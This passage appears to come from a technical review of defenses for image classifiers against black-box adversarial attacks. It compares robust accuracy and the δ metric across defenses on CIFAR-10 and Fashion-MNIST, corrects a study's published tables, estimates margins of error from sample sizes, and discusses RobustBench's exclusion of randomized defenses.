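| Lowest of the three | 0% | 36.0% | +36.0 | 0.614 |

Mul-Def is slightly worse than no defense against an attacker who can run only the pure attack, but it raises robust accuracy from 0% to 36% against one who can run all three. A value of A reported without its threat model could refer to either case. A also omits the loss of clean accuracy, which δ includes.

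But δ doesn't show how much of the loss comes from lower accuracy on clean images and how much from successful attacks. Under the mixed attack, Xie's defense and the ten-transformation version of Barrage of Random Transforms have almost the same δ, 0.743 and 0.742. The first would be the better classifier for most users when there is no attack, because it classifies 70.6% of clean images correctly, compared with 48.7% for the second. But it withstands 26.2% of attacks, while the second withstands 38.2%.

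δ also treats every image as if someone were attacking it. If attackers alter only a share q of the images, accuracy becomes p_d · (1 − qα). Using the strongest attack on each target, the four-network Mul-Def beats the undefended network only when q exceeds about 15%, and Madry-style training only when it exceeds about 31%. This counts all errors as equally costly. Where one successful attack does great harm, the defense pays off much sooner. Carlini and colleagues make the same point in general terms: if attacks are rare and errors cheap, any loss of clean accuracy may be too much.

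Both measures count a null label on an altered image as a success for the defense. For defenses that can return a null label, Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting how clean accuracy falls as the defense rejects more images. A table of correct, wrong and null labels, with clean and attacked images listed separately, would be more useful.

### The lowest result for each defense

The next table gives the lowest robust accuracy for each defense in the barrier-zone study and the type of attack that produced it. The δ values are for CIFAR-10. The last column lists boundary tests that nobody ran, where "noise-adjusted" means an attack that corrects for random answers.

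| Defense | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | δ | Missing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0%, boundary | 0%, boundary | 0.928 | – |
| Confidence thresholds | 0%, boundary | 0%, boundary | 0.928 | – |
| Mixed architectures (Liu) | 0%, boundary | 0%, boundary | 0.928 | – |
| Ensemble Diversity | 0%, boundary | 0%, boundary | 0.928 | – |
| One secret transformation (Guo) | 0%, boundary | 0%, boundary | 0.928 | – |
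| Ensemble adversarial training | 0%, boundary | 0%, boundary | 0.928 | – |
| Madry-style training | 52%, boundary | 48.9%, mixed | 0.537 | – |
| Xie | 26.2%, mixed | 19.0%, mixed | 0.743 | noise-adjusted |
| Mul-Def, four networks | 36.0%, pure | 35.0%, mixed | 0.614 | noise-adjusted |
| Mul-Def, eight networks | 38.4%, pure | 37.7%, mixed | 0.599 | noise-adjusted |
| Barrage, four transformations | 44.3%, mixed | 38.4%, mixed | 0.595 | all boundary |
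| The Odds are Odd | 57.8%, mixed | 13.5%, mixed | 0.515 | all boundary |
| BARZ-2 | 0%, boundary | 10%, boundary | 0.928 | – |
| BARZ-4 | 16%, boundary | 53%, boundary | 0.798 | – |
| BARZ-8 | 39%, boundary | 89%, boundary | 0.633 | – |
| BARZ-8R2 (random two of eight) | 68.0%, mixed | 73.0%, mixed | 0.350 | noise-adjusted |
| BARZ-8R6 (random six of eight) | 86.5%, pure | 86.5%, pure | 0.256 | noise-adjusted |

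On CIFAR-10, the three targets with the highest scores are each missing a test. BARZ-8R6 leads by a wide margin, but its robust accuracy could be 41% or lower against an attacker who repeats queries, according to the earlier estimate. The Odds are Odd comes third but was never tested against a boundary attack. Among the defenses with no missing test, Madry-style training does best on CIFAR-10 and BARZ-8 does best on Fashion-MNIST.

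### Errors in the published numbers

The study's main table lists δ for each type of attack, but it leaves the momentum method out of the pure attack while including it in the mixed one. Restoring it changes more than the decimals:

| Target | δ, pure attack, main table | δ with momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.517 | 0.572 |
| Mul-Def, four networks | 0.508 | 0.614 |
| Mul-Def, eight networks | 0.501 | 0.599 |
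| BARZ-8 | 0.226 | 0.253 |

Under the pure attack, Mul-Def appears slightly better than no defense in the main table, but it is worse than no defense when the attack uses the momentum method. Because the main table omits the momentum results, it also makes the mixed attack look like the strongest one against Mul-Def, when according to the appendix the pure attack is the strongest.

Even the appendix may not settle which attack is strongest against Mul-Def. If the pure tests included images that the target had already misclassified, as the C&W figures suggest, then 36% is roughly Mul-Def's accuracy over all test images, and its pure-attack δ falls to about 0.57. The mixed attack, at 0.603, would then be the strongest after all. Mul-Def's overall δ is about 0.6 either way, so testing with boundary attacks alone still makes it look more robust than it is.

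### How many images a result needs

A test on a sample of images has a margin of error. For a success rate r measured on n images, the usual 95% margin is

± 1.96 · √(r(1 − r)/n)

Mahmood and colleagues used 1,000 images for the substitute attacks but don't say how many they used for the boundary attacks. The boundary attack results are all whole percentages, while the substitute attack results are given to a tenth of a point. This suggests that the boundary attacks used 100 images, though rounding would produce the same pattern.

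| Measured robust accuracy | Margin with 100 images | Margin with 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | ±9.4 points | ±3.0 points |
| 84% | ±7.2 points | ±2.3 points |
| 0% | true value up to 3% | true value up to 0.3% |

(The formula gives no margin at 0%. The last row uses the largest rate at which a sample would still contain no survivors about 5% of the time.)

If the boundary tests used 100 images, the 0% results and the gap between Mul-Def's 70% and 36% are reliable, but smaller differences are not. For example, the lowest boundary result on CIFAR-10 is 87% for BARZ-8R6 and 84% for Xie's defense, a 3-point difference with a margin of error of about 10 points. Reducing the margin of error for the 84% result to 3 points would take about 575 images.

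For a randomized defense, repeating the final evaluation on each image helps less than adding images. Suppose an attack succeeds in 90% of evaluations on half the images and 10% on the other half. With 100 images evaluated once each, the 95% margin of error is about 9.8 points. Evaluating each image ten times reduces it to 8.1, but more repeats can't reduce it below 7.8, because the result still depends on which images were chosen.

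None of this covers the luck in training a substitute, which a tester can measure only by training several.

### What automated tests leave out

Adapting attacks by hand takes time, so Croce and colleagues built a public ranking that uses the same automated test for every model. RobustBench runs AutoAttack with full access to the parameters, and also accepts results from stronger attacks that others submit. To make the automated test reliable, it admits only classifiers that

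- have gradients that are generally not zero,
- use no randomness when they classify an image, and
- do not solve an optimization problem for each image.

Croce and colleagues exclude randomized classifiers from RobustBench because attacks that average gradients over random draws are often effective but sometimes not enough, and because robust accuracy means something different when a classifier's answer to the same image can vary. They promised to lift their restrictions if reliable standard tests appeared. The RobustBench project page lists the same rule, except for defenses with provable guarantees. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, recorded no update to the benchmark's code between the end of March and the end of August 2025.

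The rule would exclude Xie's defense, Mul-Def, Barrage of Random Transforms and the randomized versions of BARZ. Their absence from the ranking therefore isn't evidence that they are weak, but their designers can't use the ranking to show that they are strong. RobustBench argues that its restrictions make it possible to estimate robustness accurately, mostly without adaptive attacks, which can't be standardized because they are designed for each defense.

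The ranking doesn't replace the three black-box tests, even for models that qualify for it, because AutoAttack includes no transfer or hard-label attack and its only black-box method uses scores. This matters little for a network without gradient masking, because AutoAttack's white-box methods are stronger. Croce and colleagues note that a separate ranking based on RayS tends to overestimate robustness, even compared with the inventors' own figures. A hard-label attack is useful for exposing gradient masking, but a white-box attack is a better test of a network without it.

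AutoAttack also has an optional version for randomized classifiers. It averages gradients over 20 draws at each step, but it omits the Square attack, so it contains no black-box attack. Someone who develops a randomized defense still has to build and run the pure, mixed and noise-adjusted boundary attacks separately.
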